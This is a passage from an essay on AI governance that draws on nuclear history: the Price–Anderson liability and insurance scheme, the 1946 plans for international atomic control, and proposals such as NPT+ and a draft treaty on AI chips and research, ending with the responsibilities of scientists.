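In the 1950s, electric utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to build nuclear power stations if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor owners must carry insurance and accept all the liability for harm to the public, including harm from sabotage or theft. After a severe release, they also give up most legal defences. In return, the Act limits how much they can owe. The layers below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

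| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Private insurers, out of premiums from the plant's owner | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

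The owners pay into the pool only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The primary insurance is cheap, with an average premium in 2025 of about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

No accident covered by the Act has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. The Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the Act would limit liability for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8 billion. Critics call the Act a subsidy because it spares the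 industry part of the cost of its worst possible accidents.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes much the same bargain for frontier AI developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it had been careless, and would have to carry insurance up to a cap. Trout also thinks that the companies that go furthest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and that insurance would correct this bias by making them pay for the danger in advance through premiums.

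The obvious objection is that a company takes less care if it will never have to pay the full cost. Suppose a disaster would do damage $D$, the cap is $K$, and a precaution reduces the chance of the disaster by $\Delta p$. The precaution is worth $\Delta p \, D$ to society, but its worth to the developer is only

$$\Delta p \times \min(D, K).$$

Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage and the developer's liability is capped at $200 billion. A precaution that removes a 0.1 per cent chance of that disaster is worth $1 billion to society but only $200 million to the developer. If the precaution cost $500 million, the developer would turn it down, although everyone else should want it.

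Trout replies that bankruptcy already works as a cap. An uninsured company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so it would value the same precaution at only $50 million. Requiring it to insure up to $200 billion makes the incentive four times as strong, as long as the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium for it. This is a good answer for a company that could not pay $200 billion itself, but a poor one for Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, which is worth trillions of dollars and would have to pay less under such a cap. Trout also argues that a much higher cap would mostly make developers do less rather than take more care, but doing less may be the right response if the possible damage is that large.

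Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators, as they do in the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the primary layer of coverage, sends engineers to inspect plants. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. The institute once showed a utility's board and the federal regulator warnings that the utility's managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

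AI is harder to insure than reactors. Trout and colleagues find that most AI risk now falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor price it, and that insurers are starting to exclude it. More than 80 per cent of deployments depend on three providers, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once. Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers set up their own mutual insurer, with the government covering the largest losses. Trout now works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in this market. Five labs could match the nuclear industry's pool by contributing about $3 billion each, which the largest could afford, but a $200 billion pool would need $40 billion from each. An AI disaster might also frighten customers away from all five labs just when the labs had to pay.

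Insurers also need to agree on what counts as an accident. Radiation can be measured, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which events are AI incidents and how severe they are. Open-weight models complicate liability further because someone other than the developer may have changed the model before it caused harm. The strongest argument for making the original developer pay may be that it would discourage the developer from releasing dangerous weights. But it could also stop small companies that cannot buy the insurance from releasing harmless ones.

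A liability cap would give governments less bargaining power over AI companies than it gave them over reactor builders in 1957. Reactor builders wanted a cap before they would invest, whereas AI companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without one. They might want one after a very large court judgment, or if insurers withdraw. No payment can compensate for human extinction, the outcome that worries many researchers most. Trout leaves such uninsurable risks to a separate proposal.

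### An international owner

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the main author of their report, which they finished in March.

The consultants rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would run their own nuclear industries, promise not to build bombs, and admit inspectors. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, gives their reasons. Making fuel for a power station involves much of the same work as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what their hosts intended. Good scientists would not want to do police work, and an inspectorate without them would soon fall behind the technology. Even honest countries would suspect each other and start secret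 programmes as a precaution.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. A country that opened its own mine would be breaking the agreement whatever it meant to do with the ore, and the others would find out years before it had a weapon. The Authority would also do advanced research, to stay ahead of cheats and attract able people. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain too much by seizing those on its territory if the agreement collapsed.

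Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, changed it substantially. He left mining to private companies under supervision, added swift punishment for violators, and removed the great powers' veto over that punishment. He wanted the Soviet Union to disclose its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later. In June 1946, five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, with every country destroying its bombs within three months and the great powers keeping their veto. In December the commission voted for Baruch's plan by ten to none, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

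Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the attempt at international control failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, gives some reason to blame Baruch by contrasting the Soviet rejection of his version with a cautious interest in the original report. But Stalin was committed to his own bomb after August 1945, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to give it up. Any order of steps towards control favoured one side, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. Settling the argument over the veto would not have helped, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could only threaten war, whatever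 the voting rules were.

Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger argument here, since the original report also dealt with the American bombs last. But the report was the less provocative offer, and nobody can know how the Soviet Union would have responded to it.

The world got a weaker inspectorate, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 as part of Atoms for Peace, a programme that shared nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 and was meant to check nuclear material that countries owned themselves, much like the arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected. Its inspectors missed some undeclared plants, which partly supports the consultants' view. Summerscales adds that some countries, including India and Pakistan, used help meant for peaceful purposes to develop a bomb. However, the consultants were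 too pessimistic about inspection, since the agency eventually got stronger powers and better instruments.

Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) apply the 1946 report's idea of international control to AI, and also set out a more modest scheme called NPT+, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. NPT+ would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, under rules on its use, and share the benefits with the rest. This needs less intrusive monitoring than a ban, but it would divide the world into countries that have advanced AI and countries that depend on them. Critics have long made a similar complaint about the nuclear treaty. Hatz also reports Boudreaux's argument that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union did. A freeze on AI today would leave American companies ahead, so China would probably want something in return for agreeing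 to it.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. A coalition of countries would control AI chips and ban research that contributes to more capable general AI or helps people evade the checks, such as methods for training a model across scattered computers. Narrow, beneficial AI would stay legal. The coalition would begin with confidence-building steps, and it would lift the ban once conditions were safe. Before the ban is lifted, the draft suggests requiring a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

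The chip controls follow the consultants' best idea. A very large cluster of chips outside the agreement would be a violation whatever its owner was training, so inspectors would not have to judge intent. Under the research ban they would have to judge it again, because the same mathematics may improve both a chatbot and a program that designs medicines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance but does not settle where to draw the line between forbidden and permitted research. By the draft treaty's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which is few enough to keep a register but many more than the physicists whom Szilard failed to keep from publishing. The ban would again raise First Amendment problems in the United States, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

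Detection also does not stop a country that breaks the agreement openly, as the draft acknowledges. The agreement's other members would then have to decide how much force they were willing to use, a question that the argument over the veto obscured in 1946.

### What is left for the scientists to decide?

Held's passengers were to blame only if they could have acted together, and state controls can give scientists that ability. Joliot published partly because he doubted that everyone else would keep quiet. If a licence or treaty stopped every lab at once, researchers could no longer use their rivals' work as an excuse to continue, and they could stop without losing their careers to those rivals.

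Secrecy laws give researchers the least in return. They make colleagues keep quiet, which Szilard never fully managed to do, but they can also silence warnings. After the war, scientists tried to explain that no single "atomic secret" was keeping the Soviet Union from a bomb and that it mostly lacked industry and money. Zaidi and Dafoe find that this had little effect, and opponents of international control kept invoking the secret. Critics of classified AI research would be in a similar position, unable to show the public the evidence. A researcher who thought the government was misusing a method might have to break the law to say so.

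A licence gives some engineers real power, because somebody has to write and sign the safety case, and the company can't run the model if the engineers who understand it refuse. How useful this power is depends on whether they can speak to the regulator without their managers present. A licence may also lead staff to treat any risk below the official limit as somebody else's responsibility, even though they may be the first to notice that the limit is in the wrong place.

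Under a scheme like Price–Anderson, the company pays and the individual researcher usually owes nothing. That is fair to a junior employee, but it does little to make anyone think about what he is building. At the US government's own nuclear sites, the government covers the damages, but employees and directors of the contractors who run the sites can go to prison if they knowingly and wilfully break safety rules. A similar rule for AI would give an engineer a strong reason to refuse an unsafe order, and a law to cite to the manager who gave it. Insurers could help too, since they have money at stake and want to hear about problems that a company would rather hide.

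The consultants of 1946 imagined the most ambitious role for scientists. Researchers at the Atomic Development Authority would have studied the most dangerous questions without giving the answers to any one government. Under MIRI's draft, most frontier researchers would have to stop their current work, but the coalition would rely on them to judge when it was safe to resume.

Scientists can influence such plans most while governments are still drafting them, but in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into civilian control at home than into examining the international proposals. Scientists would also have to answer for their advice. The consultants were willing to leave some reactors under national control because they believed the fuel could be "denatured", or contaminated so that it would be very hard to use in bombs, but denaturing doesn't work. An expert who assures a government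 today that safety training makes an open-weight model harmless would be making much the same mistake.
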